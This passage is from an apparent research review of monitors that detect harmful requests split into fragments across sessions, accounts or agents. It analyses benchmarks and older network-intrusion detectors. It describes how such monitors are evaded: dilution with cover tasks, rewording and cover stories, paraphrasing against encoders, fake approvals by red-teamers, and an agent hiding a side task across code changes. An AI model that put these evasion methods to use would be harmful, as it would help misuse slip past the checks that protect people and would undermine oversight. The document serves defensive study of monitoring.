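The table doesn't show whether the ordering itself affects detection, because each attack type appears in only one ordering. The uniform ordering looks hardest, with two misses in four attacks compared with one in 22 for the rest, but the two missed types would probably be hard to detect in any order. One is a "mosaic" of legitimate questions that reveal something sensitive only when somebody combines the answers, and the other is silent cooperation between several agents.

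The orderings also differ less than their names suggest. In the examples that Azarafrooz prints, a sequential attack has fragments in sessions 5, 11 and 17, and a uniform attack has them in sessions 5, 11, 17 and 23, so both have five other sessions between neighbouring fragments. An attack with rising suspicion uses sessions 6, 12, 17, 21 and 24, so the gaps shrink from five sessions to two as the requests become more openly harmful. The burst example uses sessions 6, 7 and 14, and its long quiet period is six harmless sessions. Gaps this short pose no difficulty for a detector that keeps a few dozen requests in memory.

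### The "temporal evasion" attack

In CSTM-Bench, the full-log reader missed an attack called "temporal evasion", but the bounded-buffer reader caught it. This seems to show directly that many harmless sessions can hide an attack and that a better memory can make it detectable again.

This is one scenario, and its details don't support an explanation based on time. The per-session judge, which has no memory, also caught it, so at least one session looked bad enough by itself. Two other attacks use the same flood-then-needle ordering, and the full-log reader caught both. Those attacks were shorter, with 22 and 23 messages compared with 36 here, but the full-log reader also caught attacks with 37 and 40 messages.

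The buffer's success doesn't show what happens when a memory fills up, either. The buffer has 50 places, so 36 messages could not fill it, and even the longest of the 26 attack scenarios on this split has only 40. The buffer therefore never had to discard an entry to make room. Its advantage must come from something else, such as leaving out messages that look routine, sorting the rest by how suspicious they look, or the different instructions the language model receives with it.

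The benchmark's timing score, detection depth, would not reveal an effect of clock time either. If a detector stops a campaign at the second of four fragments, the score is the same whether the first two fragments arrived a minute or a year apart. Detection depth is a reasonable measure of how much the attacker obtained, but it doesn't measure how long a detector's memory lasts.

### Port scans: counting attempts instead of seconds

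Network security has an older literature on attackers who slow down to avoid detection. In a port scan, a remote computer tries to connect to many addresses at a site to find servers it could break into. Early detectors counted connections within a time window. One flagged any source that contacted more than 15 different addresses in its window. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) points out that an attacker who knows the window's length can evade such a rule by scanning more slowly.

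Their alternative counts attempts and ignores the time between them. It relies on the fact that a scanner doesn't know which addresses have working servers, so most of his connections fail, while most of an ordinary visitor's succeed. For each remote address, the detector multiplies together the evidence from every attempt to reach a new local address:

$$\Lambda = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(Y_i \mid \text{scanner})}{P(Y_i \mid \text{ordinary visitor})}.$$

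Here $Y_i$ is the success or failure of attempt $i$. Jung and colleagues assumed that a scanner succeeds 20% of the time and a visitor 80%, so each failure multiplies $\Lambda$ by 4 and each success divides it by 4. They aimed to detect 99% of scanners and wrongly flag 1% of visitors, and the theory then gives an upper threshold of 99 and a lower one of 1/99. Four failures in a row bring $\Lambda$ to 256, so the detector flags a scan, while four successes in a row clear the visitor. While $\Lambda$ is between the thresholds, the detector waits for the next attempt, however long that takes.

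Jung and colleagues tested their detector on 24-hour records from two research laboratories, the larger of which had about 6,000 computers and received 15.6 million connections that day. The detector found all 129 scanners that the laboratories' existing system had flagged, after an average of 4.0 attempts at one site and 4.3 at the other, whereas the existing system waited for 20 different addresses. At the larger site, the new detector wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 apparently harmless computers (1.2%), mostly shared relays and programs that index the web. Some uncertainty remains about which computers were harmless. Jung and colleagues call their own argument "nearly circular" because they had to separate undiagnosed scanners from harmless visitors by their share of failed connections, which the detector also uses.

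The detector still missed some slow attackers. Of 83 computers that were spreading known worms, 11 had made too few attempts to be classified when the day's record ended. A detector that kept its state for longer could have continued counting their attempts, but a 24-hour record can't show how well that works over weeks.

Several of the detector's properties also matter for distributed attacks on AI services. It needs no time window, and for each source it stores only the addresses tried, the current $\Lambda$ and the verdict. But it has to store these for every source, and the larger laboratory had 190,928 sources in one day. It also evaluates each source address separately, so an attacker who changes address starts again at $\Lambda = 1$, as would an attacker on an AI service who opens a new account that can't be linked to the old one.

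Old state can also become misleading. Jung and colleagues note that over time one network address may stand for several computers, and one computer may use several addresses. Alsaleh and van Oorschot, in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, add that computers and services at the site itself are added and removed. An AI service that kept evidence against an account for a year would have a similar problem if the account had a new owner.

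The largest difference between detecting scanners and detecting AI fragments is the strength of the evidence. A failed connection is four times as likely from a scanner as from a visitor, and the paper's formula then gives an average of 5.4 attempts before a verdict. A detector of AI fragments would do equally well if its judge flagged 50% of fragments and 5% of harmless requests. If the judge flagged only 10% of fragments and the same 5% of harmless requests, the detector would need about 218 fragments to reach a verdict, and the campaign would be over long before then. Removing the time limit helps only if each fragment provides enough evidence for the detector to reach a verdict before the campaign ends.

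A scanner can also cancel the evidence against him by alternating between addresses he knows to work and ones he doesn't. $\Lambda$ then goes up and down by the same factor and never reaches a threshold. Cover tasks could have the same effect on an AI service that counts harmless requests in a user's favor.

### Password guessing spread over months

Some attackers combine slowness with many sources. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) describes a system that received 216 login attempts in 32 hours, 138 of them from unique addresses. The attacker worked through user names in alphabetical order from "aaa", and the attempts peaked at 20 an hour. Because the attempts were spread over so many addresses, programs that block an address after repeated failures had little to react to.

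Javed and Paxson (2013), in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, looked for such attacks in eight years of login records from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, covering 4,364 users and 2,243 servers. SSH is a standard way to log in to a remote computer. They first removed the obvious attackers, who failed to log in at least 20 times on one server within an hour without ever succeeding. Then they looked at the login failure rate of the whole site instead of judging each source separately.

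Like the port-scan detector, Javed and Paxson's detector counts events instead of measuring time. It records the number of failures in each group of 100 logins, however long the group takes. They explain the choice with two time windows of equal length. If 25 of 50 logins fail in one window and 2 of 4 fail in the other, the failure rates are equal, but the first window is far more alarming because two failures can easily happen by chance.

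The detector then adds up small excesses. If $Y_n$ is the number of failures in group $n$, it computes

$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + Y_n - 7 - 5)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_n$ exceeds a threshold $H$. The 7 is the normal number of failures, and the 5 is an allowance that brings the sum back to zero in ordinary traffic. An attack that adds 10 failures to each group raises $S$ by 5 each time, so with $H = 20$ the alarm goes off at the fifth group. The site has about five groups a day, which gives these averages:

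| Threshold $H$ | Time between false alarms | Delay before detecting the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 29 days | 3 groups, or 0.6 days |
| 20 | 2 years | 5 groups, or 1 day |
| 30 | 55 years | 7 groups, or 1.4 days |

Waiting for two more groups makes false alarms more than twenty times rarer. These figures come from a model that treats the groups as independent, and real users caused more false alarms than it predicts. At $H = 20$, the model predicts about 4 false alarms in eight years. (The paper converts the same figure to two a year, or 16 in total, which appears to be a slip.) When Javed and Paxson ran the detector on records with the attackers removed, it raised 12. Failures probably cluster, for example when somebody forgets a password or a program keeps using an old one.

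Dozens of distributed attacks were found in the full records, the longest lasting about a month and a half. A detector that judged each source separately would have missed all of them. This is good evidence that adding up weak signals across sources can reveal attacks that go on for weeks.

Waiting longer between guesses still helps the attacker, even against a detector that doesn't measure time. More legitimate logins arrive between the guesses, so fewer of the attacker's failures fall into each group of 100. Javed and Paxson estimate that an attacker can make about 45 guesses a day at this site without detection.

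For AI services, the number of attempts matters most. A password guesser needs thousands of tries, and the detector at $H = 20$ allows about 50 before it responds. The campaigns in FragBench have at most 16 fragments, so such a detector would miss a single campaign. It might flag someone who ran many campaigns at once or retried refused fragments hundreds of times.

An alarm about the whole site also doesn't identify the attackers. To find them, Javed and Paxson excluded people who had logged in successfully before, then searched by hand for sources that tried the same servers or user names. Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr suggest in *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts* that attempts can also be linked by software, because an attacker probably runs the same software on all his machines. Traces of that software could connect two attempts a month apart, as long as the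 service has kept a record of the first. A program that splits up tasks for an attack on an AI service may leave similar traces in its wording, unless the attacker has it reword each fragment differently.

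## How much do cover tasks and background traffic hide?

An attacker who waits between fragments relies on other requests arriving in the meantime. The attacker can also send harmless requests or pick a service that is busy all day. In either case, the detector may still have every fragment on record. If it does, any loss of recall comes from the fragments being diluted among other requests.

Three kinds of harmless material can dilute an attack: padding in the same message as a fragment, cover tasks from the attacker's own accounts, and background traffic from everybody else. Each kind puts a strain on different detectors:

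| Detector | Padding | Cover tasks | Background traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge of single sessions | Has to find the fragment in a longer text | No effect on recall if each task has its own session | No effect on recall |
| Reader of one account's full log | More text to read | More text to read | No effect |
| Reader of the whole service's log | More text to read | More text to read | More text to read, usually by far the largest share |
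| Buffer of one account's most suspicious requests | A padded fragment may score too low to enter | Take up places only if they look suspicious | No effect |
| Clustering monitor across accounts | The vector reflects the padding as well as the fragment | Mostly land in other clusters | Suspicious-looking harmless requests join the attacker's clusters |

Apart from dilution, background traffic increases the number of false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions raises ten times as many false alarms when there are ten times as many harmless sessions. The detector can therefore become unusable in heavy traffic even if its recall, the share of campaigns it catches, stays the same.

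### Padding inside a message

Research on a related problem, detecting malicious agent skills, provides a good measurement of how much padding hides. An agent skill is a package of instructions and files that gives an AI agent a new ability, and some published skills hide a malicious instruction in pages of ordinary documentation. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) compares two ways of finding them. In the first, a judge reads the whole content, and in the second, a program finds the most suspicious passage and gives it to the judge. Of 82 confirmed hidden malicious skills, the first method found 37 (45%) and the second found 68 (83%).

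Both percentages are probably too high as estimates of recall. Reading everything found 14 hidden malicious skills that the other method missed, and adding the other method's 68 gives 82. The total of 82 therefore seems to leave out any skills that both methods missed. The comparison is still informative, since 45 skills were found only when the program located the passage first. Reading everything did better on short attacks full of telltale keywords, where little padding obscured them.

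This result may not carry over fully to fragments. A malicious instruction in a skill looks bad once isolated, but a well-made fragment looks harmless even without its padding. Removing the padding should help most against attackers whose fragments look slightly suspicious on their own.

CSTM-Bench pads its messages, but it has no unpadded version of the same attacks, so it can't measure how much the padding hides. Azarafrooz uses five kinds of padding. A fragment may be one paragraph of a long document, one turn in a pasted chat history, one section of a review request, one item in a list of tasks, or one of several competing snippets. The padding always suits the assistant that receives it, because a customer-support assistant that received pages of Python code would have good reason to raise an alarm even if the message contained no attack.

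The messages may also contain less padding than the stated range of 2–20% attack text suggests. Azarafrooz prints three messages with the position of the attack passage marked, and the passage makes up 29%, 57% and 80% of the text. These examples come from the reworded version of the dataset, so the marked positions may no longer be exact. The marked passages also include some harmless cover story, so the suspicious share is smaller than these percentages.

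### Harmless tasks between the fragments

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, who built DecomposedHarm, inserted random harmless subtasks between the harmful ones in a single conversation. This made the attacks harder to recognise, as Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi report in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026).

Pramod and colleagues rebuilt this test with an agent that uses tools. They took 582 harmful tasks from DecomposedHarm, each already split into 3 to 13 requests, and inserted a harmless request into each gap between requests with a probability of one half. The median task has seven requests, so its six gaps receive three insertions on average. About 70% of the requests in such a conversation still serve the attack, so the attack is only mildly diluted. A monitor could also learn fairly easily to ignore random tasks, because they are unrelated to the rest of the conversation,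 but this would not filter out a cover task on the same subject as the attack.

Inserted tasks can also make recall misleading, because a false alarm on one of them counts as catching the attack. Pramod and colleagues propose a stricter score that credits a monitor only if its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal. Their best monitors could tell split attacks from harmless conversations with an AUC of 0.95, but all 17 monitor configurations did poorly at flagging the attacks at the right time. A test that counted flags anywhere could therefore underestimate how much cover tasks weaken monitoring.

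Cover tasks in separate sessions are a problem for detectors that summarise a user's history. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) examines a detector that compresses earlier sessions into a small memory, an approach taken from CSTM-Bench. Isak and Dressman say in their introduction that the detector became worse at recognising attackers either when harmless sessions diluted the attack or when an attacker repeated material until the attack's earlier stages dropped out of the memory.

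Their own detector avoids this by keeping an inventory for each user, much like the ledger of released capabilities described earlier. Experts first list the capabilities that each type of attack requires, such as a fake login page or code that sends emails. The detector turns session $t$ into a row $b_t$ of zeros and ones, with a one for each listed capability that the session actually produced, and adds it to the inventory:

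$$I_t = I_{t-1} \lor b_t.$$

The symbol $\lor$ means that an entry is one if it was one before or is one in the new session. The detector flags the user when the inventory covers a chosen share of some attack's list. A cover task, such as a session about birthday cards, leaves the inventory unchanged, so running more of them does not hide what an attacker has already obtained.

This design's weakness is that innocent users' inventories never shrink either. Suppose an attack requires six capabilities, the detector flags anyone with three of them, and each harmless session has an independent 1% chance of producing each capability. About 8% of innocent users will have reached three after 20 sessions, and more than 99% after 200. Harmless activity therefore makes this detector less useful too, but by causing false alarms rather than missed attacks. The service could delete old entries, but an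 attacker could then wait for the deletion, as with any other time window.

The inventory also fails against an attacker who spreads the fragments over several accounts, as would any record kept separately for each account. Isak and Dressman leave this case to future work.

### CSTM-Bench's dilution split

Azarafrooz built the dilution split of CSTM-Bench to measure dilution across sessions. It has 26 attack scenarios and 28 harmless ones. The 14 hard harmless scenarios follow two patterns for each of seven assistants. The first is the long run of routine approvals described earlier. In the second, parallel agents receive partial instructions that look coordinated when read together but break no rules.

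Each attack scenario places a single campaign among ordinary work sessions. Azarafrooz describes 20 harmless sessions per attack session, but the published counts suggest 20 per scenario. The 26 attack scenarios contain 629 sessions, of which 109 are fragments and 520 are harmless, or exactly 20 harmless sessions per scenario. That is fewer than five harmless sessions per fragment, about a quarter of the ratio Azarafrooz describes. Because the readers receive one log for the whole scenario, the harmless sessions can represent either cover tasks or background traffic.

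The full-log reader missed three of the 26 attacks, and the reader with a 50-entry buffer missed one. The buffer reader also raised fewer false alarms on the 14 hard scenarios, three compared with the full-log reader's seven. Neither reader flagged any of the plain scenarios.

Azarafrooz concludes that harmless material drowned out the three attacks that the full-log reader missed. Truncation cannot explain the misses, because even the longest log took up only 14.8% of the model's context window.

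The results of the per-session judge, which uses the same language model, give some support for this. The judge flagged at least one session in each of the three missed scenarios, so the model could apparently find enough evidence in a single session but not act on it when that session was part of a long log. But the judge also raises more false alarms, and its instructions are to decide whether one session breaks the assistant's rules, while the full-log reader has to find an attack pattern across sessions. The two readers may simply differ in how readily they flag anything.

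CSTM-Bench doesn't measure how much the 20 harmless sessions in each attack scenario reduce the full-log reader's recall, because it never gives the reader the same attacks and instructions without those sessions. Its results rule out truncation and make dilution a plausible explanation. Because the number of harmless sessions is fixed, the results also can't show whether recall would fall further with 40 or 200.

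Other research makes the explanation more credible. Pramod and colleagues cite Arike and others (2026), who found that monitors often do better when they receive less material. They also describe an experiment by Hills and others (2026) in which an agent spread a hidden side task over several code changes. Giving monitors more of the history did not stop it, and only a monitor that tracked growing suspicion caught it.

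### How the buffer leaves out harmless messages

The buffer's filter decides what is unusual for a particular assistant. A language model first writes short example sentences that respect the assistant's rules. A program turns them into vectors and fits a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Each incoming message, as a vector $x$, then gets the score

$$s(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

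which grows with the distance from the examples. The message enters the buffer if its score is above a threshold that 90% of the examples stay below. The filter needs no examples of attacks to do this, because the threshold depends only on the sentences that respect the rules.

As the previous section explained, the buffer never filled up in these scenarios, so any shortening of the log must come from this filter. It is hard to say how much the filter removed, because the published results don't include the number of messages that entered the buffer. The filter turns each padded message into one vector, and a message of several thousand characters may look unusual next to short example sentences even when it is harmless. If most harmless messages passed the filter for this reason, the buffer did little to reduce the dilution. The buffer reader also has its own instructions, and Azarafrooz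 lists how much they contributed to the improvement as an open question.

The improvement could be due to chance. The buffer reader caught two attacks that the full-log reader missed, and missed none that the full-log reader caught. If the two readers were equally good, both disagreements would favour the buffer reader one time in four. The drop in hard false alarms from 7 to 3 is somewhat stronger evidence. Even in the best case for the buffer reader, where its three false alarms are among the full-log reader's seven, all four disagreements would favour it by chance one time in sixteen. Azarafrooz also warns that the confidence intervals overlap and that the numbers only indicate a direction.

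### Ten or a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one

Brown and colleagues tested much heavier traffic, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and repeated the test with five different samples of harmless traffic. For the 272 harmful conversations in their example stream, that means 2,720 or 27,200 harmless ones. The last column of the table shows these numbers multiplied by the false positive rates, on the assumption that the lower of the two recall figures at 10 to 1 belongs to the lower false positive rate.

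| Harmless per harmful | Monitor | Campaign recall | Harmless conversations with a refusal | Number in the example stream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1% | 2.35% | 64 |
| 10 | Clustering | 87.2% | 3.09% | 84 |
| 10 | Stateless | 75.0% | 2.72% | 74 |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% | 400 |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% | 1,170 |
| 100 | Stateless | 55% | 1.47% | 400 |
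| 100 | Stateless | 85.0% | 9.01% | 2,451 |

Extra traffic alone does not explain the fall in recall from 87% to 66% in the table. The monitor with 65.8% recall also runs at a stricter operating point, with less than half the false positive rate. At a looser operating point, it reaches 85.0% recall in the same heavy traffic.

Interpolating linearly between the two clustering results at 100 to 1 allows a rough comparison at equal false positive rates. It gives a recall of about 72% at a false positive rate of 2.35% and about 77% at 3.09%. Recall at 10 to 1 is 81% and 87% at those rates, so the heavier traffic seems to lower recall by about 10 points. On this estimate, about half of the apparent fall from 87% to 66% would come from the stricter threshold. The loss from heavier traffic may be smaller, since the curve between two operating points usually lies above a straight line between them.

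The stateless monitor could serve as a check on this estimate, because other people's requests can't change the score it gives a fragment. At a fixed threshold, its recall should be the same in both streams, apart from sampling differences. The same straight-line method gives it about 60% recall at a false positive rate of 2.72% in the heavy traffic, compared with the 75% that Brown and colleagues measured in the light traffic. The curve may bend enough to close that gap. If it doesn't, the larger stream must contain harmless conversations that look more suspicious, which would also explain some of the clustering monitor's loss.

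The figures in the table do not clearly support Brown and colleagues' conclusion that the clustering monitor's advantage over the stateless one narrows as traffic grows. At 10 to 1, the clustering monitor is 6 to 12 points ahead at roughly similar false positive rates. At 100 to 1, it is about 11 points ahead at the same false positive rate, and it reaches 85% recall with less than half as many false alarms.

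False alarms are the larger practical problem. Recall is nearly the same in the second and fifth rows of the table, but the number of harmless conversations refused rises from 84 to 1,170. If the example stream contains the 50 attacks from the experiment, wrongful refusals rise from about 2 to about 28 per attack caught. Most of the increase comes from the tenfold growth in traffic, which would produce 840 wrongful refusals even at an unchanged false positive rate. To get back to 84 with that much traffic, the monitor would need a false positive rate of 0.31%, about a fifth of the lowest rate in the table.

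Real services may have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. At 10,000 to 1, a false positive rate of 4.30% would wrongly flag 430 harmless conversations for every harmful conversation, even if recall stayed at 85%. A service could hardly refuse every flagged conversation automatically, but it might use the flags to choose which ones to check more slowly and carefully.

### Why more traffic makes grouping harder

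Harmless requests can shift the centres of the clustering monitor's clusters, so that later fragments are put in different clusters from earlier ones. Harmless requests that look suspicious can also take up the few places in the evidence that the second language model reads. The model then judges a fragment alongside unrelated material instead of the rest of the campaign.

More background traffic also tends to make attacks harder to catch for any detector that scores groups of accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) explains that, to raise few false alarms, such a detector needs a threshold above the score of nearly every harmless group, including the strangest one of the week. Among 40 bakery customers, the most suspicious-looking pair may have asked about flour and honey on the same day. Among 40,000, some honest customers will by coincidence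 have asked about everything in the recipe. The highest harmless score tends to rise with the number of customers, while the rival's score stays the same.

How much background traffic hides depends on what the other customers ask for. Traffic about unrelated subjects adds few high-scoring groups, whereas matched controls add many, so Sun and colleagues report blocks of matched controls separately from blocks of ordinary background requests. Brown and colleagues used a lot of traffic, but most of it was about unrelated subjects, so their result probably understates how much the same amount would hide on a service with many security professionals.

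### What FragBench's detectors may be recognising

FragBench seems to give a much more favourable result, with F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.96. Mehta and colleagues call its harmless sessions "cover sessions", but they are complete harmless chains in separate files from the attacks, so this report counts them as background traffic. The record format has a field for harmless fragments inside an attack chain, but none of the reported experiments varies how many there are.

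The scores also come from a test with very little background traffic. For the sparsest campaign, almost all the test events are harmless and the best graph model is 94.7% accurate, so it must flag about 5% of harmless events. The weakest detector, a set of decision trees, flags about 16%. With a 5% false positive rate, an overall F1 of 0.956 is possible only if harmless events are scarce. The scores for the single campaigns imply roughly three attack events for every two harmless ones.

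F1 depends heavily on the ratio of harmless events to attack events. Suppose the best model finds 95% of attack events and wrongly flags 5.3% of harmless ones, which fits the published scores. Its F1 would fall from 0.96 to about 0.77 with ten harmless events for each attack event, and to about 0.26 with a hundred, even though it would be just as good at telling the two apart. FragBench's F1 scores therefore can't be compared with results from streams in which attacks are rare.

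A chain's score is the highest score of any event in it. A false positive rate of 5.3% per event would therefore lead the detector to flag about 89% of harmless 40-event chains if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster, so the real share should be lower, but Mehta and colleagues report no figure for whole chains.

It is also unclear whether the detectors recognise attacks at all, because their input leaves out the text the agent wrote. Some of the 121 features of each event describe the event itself, including whether it is a tool call or a result, whether it succeeded, its place in the session, how many bytes were sent and received, and which of the 20 most common tools the agent used. The rest describe the linked events, including how many there are, which tools they used and how many failed.

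The attack records come from agents that ran the fragments in a sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the harmless records, inventing all the sessions of a chain, including the tool results, usually in one response. Mehta and colleagues chose this method because running the harmless chains would have been expensive. They gave the model target ranges for the size of files and messages and had it add errors, such as missing files, to about 30% of the fragments.

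A detector could therefore learn to tell recorded runs from invented ones. Real tools fail at their own rate and return results of irregular length. A language model that aims for given ranges may not reproduce this, and byte counts and failures are both among the features. The choice of tools could also distinguish the runs, because the sandbox has special tools for password guessing and for sending out stolen data, while the harmless chains deal with subjects such as documentation and course preparation. A detector can legitimately flag an attack that needs such a tool, but doing so is weak evidence that it would catch attackers who use only ordinary ones.

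Nobody has shown that the detectors rely on such differences, but two fairly simple tests would help find out. One is to run some harmless chains in the same sandbox and see whether the detectors still treat them as harmless. The other is to train a detector only on byte counts and failures. If it scored nearly as well as the full model, the high F1 would be weak evidence that the full model recognises campaigns.

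*SwarmReconGuard* (2026), a benchmark for detecting groups of agents that explore a system together, tries to remove such shortcuts in advance. One of its harmless workloads includes legitimate use of diagnostic functions, so using them doesn't by itself identify an attacker. Another explores the system widely, and a third sends large amounts of repetitive traffic, so a detector that flags novelty or volume will raise false alarms. In one scenario, attackers are hidden in a larger harmless population and make up 20% of the total. This tests mixing more directly than FragBench does, but four harmless members per attacker still provide much less cover than the traffic in Brown and colleagues' streams.

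## How much does rewording the fragments hide?

Waiting, cover tasks and heavy traffic leave the text of each fragment unchanged. An attacker can also change the text, which affects most detectors because they read, embed or classify it. "Rewording" covers four different changes, and researchers often make several of them at once:

| Change | How the rival might ask about the oven | Who tested something similar |
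| --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary | "How hot is the baking chamber?" | Red team of Brown and colleagues, by renaming files |
| Stated purpose | "I'm testing a thermometer. What should it read when your cakes go in?" | Azarafrooz, with sessions presented as authorised work |
| Language or register | The plain question in Portuguese, or as a formal memo | Sun and colleagues, in the 91-task benchmark |
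| Way of splitting | "What do you do in the last hour before the cake is ready?" | Sun and colleagues, with a splitting model new to TwinGate |

Changing a fragment's vocabulary mainly affects detectors that match word patterns or compare vectors. Giving the fragment a new purpose is more of a problem for a language model that judges intent. If the task is split differently, a new question may ask for half of one piece and half of another, so a detector with a fixed list of pieces has nothing to match it to.

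A cover story seems to lower the attacker's solve rate only slightly. With gpt-oss-120b as supervisor and ten subagents, Brown and colleagues measured a solve rate of 40.0% when the jobs were described openly and 36.7% when they were disguised as ordinary engineering. With GLM-5 as supervisor, the rates were 100% and 90%. There were only ten tasks, so differences this small could be due to chance.

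### How rewording splits a cluster

The clustering monitor described earlier compares requests as vectors. Suppose, for simplicity, that the vectors have two dimensions and equal length. Each request is then a direction, and the similarity of two requests is the cosine of the angle between them. A request joins the nearest cluster if the similarity is at least 0.90, which means an angle of at most 26°. A second model reviews a request if its cluster already has three suspicious entries. These invented angles show what rewording can do:

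| The rival's question | Plain wording | Reworded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flour | 0° | 0° |
| Honey | 10° | 10° |
| Oven temperature | 15° | 40°, as a thermometer test |
| Resting time | 20° | 50°, as a question about staff shifts |

In the plain wording, all four questions fall into one cluster, and the fourth triggers a review. In the reworded version, the first two form a cluster with its centre at 5°. The oven question is 35° away from that centre, a similarity of 0.82, so it starts a new cluster, which the question about resting time then joins. Each cluster has two entries, so the monitor never triggers a review.

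The service could lower the threshold to 0.80, which allows an angle of 37°. This puts all four reworded questions back in one cluster, centred at 25°. But suppose a school cook who really is testing a thermometer sends a question at 45°. At the old threshold, her question is in a cluster with two of the rival's, which is too few for a review. Lowering the threshold puts it with all four, and the second model classifies it as a possible fifth step of his campaign. Because the rival copied the wording of honest people, a detector that groups his questions despite that wording will tend to include their questions too.

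A lower threshold also brings in people whose requests have nothing to do with the campaign. If unrelated requests were spread evenly in all directions, 5% of them would meet the 0.90 threshold for a given centre in three dimensions, and 10% would meet a threshold of 0.80. In ten dimensions, the shares would be about 0.008% and 0.16%. Among 27,200 harmless conversations, that is about 2 at 0.90 and 42 at 0.80. Real requests cluster by subject, so the actual numbers depend on what else customers ask about.

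The red team of Brown and colleagues scattered campaigns over nearby clusters in this way, by renaming files and paths or using other words for the same job. Their fix is to have the monitor check several related clusters. In the bakery example, a monitor that checked the two nearest clusters would find three earlier entries when the question about resting time arrived, and would review it. This keeps the clusters narrow, which lowering the threshold would not. However, the monitor would still review the school cook's question, because it is near the same two clusters.

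It is unclear how much this repair helps, because Brown and colleagues don't report recall before and after it. They also don't specify how many clusters the monitor consults. They acknowledge that an attacker who works very hard to disguise the tasks can still hide evidence.

Rewording can also expose an attacker, because the monitor drops exact duplicates but counts a reworded copy as a new entry. The rival who splits the recipe into only three suspicious questions finishes before his cluster has three earlier entries. But if one answer is useless and he rewords the question, the cluster has three entries by the time he sends his last question, and the monitor reviews it. The same kind of reuse helped Brown and colleagues' monitor catch ordinary jailbreaks, even when the attackers switched user names.

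Some red-teamers used fake classifier results and fake approvals to try to persuade the monitor that a request had already been cleared. The monitor caught 528 of 644 such sessions (82%), a high rate against people who could see its scores, but it missed the other 116.

### Paraphrasing against a trained encoder

When Sun and colleagues replaced TwinGate's specially trained encoder with a larger general-purpose one, detection got much worse. This suggests fragments can be hard to group by ordinary similarity even before anyone rewords them.

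The researchers then had a language model paraphrase every fragment from an automated attacker. Attack success rose from about 9% to 16%, compared with 99% without a defence. It reached 18% in a harsher test, where the attacker had the encoder's exact weights and used them to compute extra text that pushed each fragment away from those already blocked. Attacks that placed a fragment among harmless text, to make it resemble requests that TwinGate had allowed, succeeded only 2–10% of the time.

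Paraphrasing therefore nearly doubled the attacker's success, but TwinGate kept most of its effect. The 16% may understate how often the paraphrases escaped detection, because an attack also fails if a paraphrase loses a detail and the answer becomes useless. The paper doesn't report how often the paraphrased attacks succeed without TwinGate.

Sun and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why paraphrasing should get harder as a campaign grows. Each new fragment has to be far enough from all earlier ones. If each earlier fragment rules out a share $\gamma$ of the usable wordings, independently of the others, then the share left for fragment $i$ is at most

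$$(1-\gamma)^{i-1}.$$

With $\gamma$ = 30%, for example, 17% of wordings remain for the sixth fragment, so the attacker needs about 6 tries to find one. For the sixteenth fragment he needs about 210. An attacker with a copy of the encoder can test that many wordings on his own computer without sending any to the service. Very fine splitting therefore remains computationally feasible at this value of $\gamma$, at least for the campaign sizes in the benchmarks, although Sun and colleagues conclude that it becomes intractable.

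TwinGate succeeded against a splitting model left out of its training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which shows that it hadn't merely memorised one model's style. The result is only limited evidence that it would catch other ways of splitting a task, because the training data included splits by Qwen3-32B, from the same family, and all the models worked within the same attack program. A person who divided the task differently might be harder to catch.

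### The reworded split of CSTM-Bench

In CSTM-Bench, Azarafrooz tested all his detectors on the same attacks before and after rewording. For rewording, he selected the 113 sessions in the attack scenarios that the per-session judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had flagged. A stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.7, rewrote the user's messages in each session until the judge no longer flagged it or six attempts had failed. The rewriter had to keep concrete details such as web addresses, file paths and tool names, because a detector could use these to connect the sessions. It succeeded with 90 sessions, and the other 23 kept their original wording.

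| Detector | Attacks caught, original wording | Attacks caught, reworded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per-session judge | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 |
| Full-log reader | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 |
| Bounded-buffer reader | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 |

The judge's fall to 14 is a result of the method, because the rewriter kept rewording the fragments until this same judge raised no objection. The fall measures how often the rewriter succeeded within six attempts and is little evidence about how any other judge would do.

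The full-log reader's loss is more informative because the rewriter never received its verdicts. Azarafrooz attributes the loss to the new cover stories, which present the sessions as scheduled tests, approved security exercises or compliance rehearsals. These stories misled both detectors even though the sessions still contained the addresses and file names. The reworded split therefore mainly tests the effect of changing the sessions' stated purpose, and it can't isolate the effect of new vocabulary.

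Azarafrooz didn't reword the harmless scenarios, so false alarms stayed the same on both splits. On the reworded split, the full-log reader flags half of the attacks and half of the hard harmless scenarios, which resemble attacks. The per-session judge flags 54% of the attacks and 64% of the hard harmless scenarios, so neither detector can tell the two apart any longer. The buffer reader still distinguishes them, flagging 73% of the attacks and 21% of the hard harmless scenarios.

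### Campaigns that no single session gives away

After the rewording, 12 of the 26 campaigns contained no session that the judge flagged. (The paper also states that the rewriter fully cleared 14 and left 12, but this reverses the numbers in its results.) These 12 are the cases for which a service would want a detector with memory. Azarafrooz lists the attacks that each detector missed, so we can work out how the two readers did on them before and after rewording:

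| Campaigns, grouped by the judge's verdict after rewording | Number | Full-log reader, before and after | Buffer reader, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge still flags a session | 14 | 12, then 8 | 14, then 13 |
| Judge flags no session | 12 | 11, then 5 | 11, then 6 |

A detector that reads the full log catches 5 of the 12 campaigns that it misses when it reads each session separately. These 5 include credential harvesting and a supply-chain attack, in which the same tool calls, user names or package files appear in several sessions. The detector can connect these traces regardless of the cover story.

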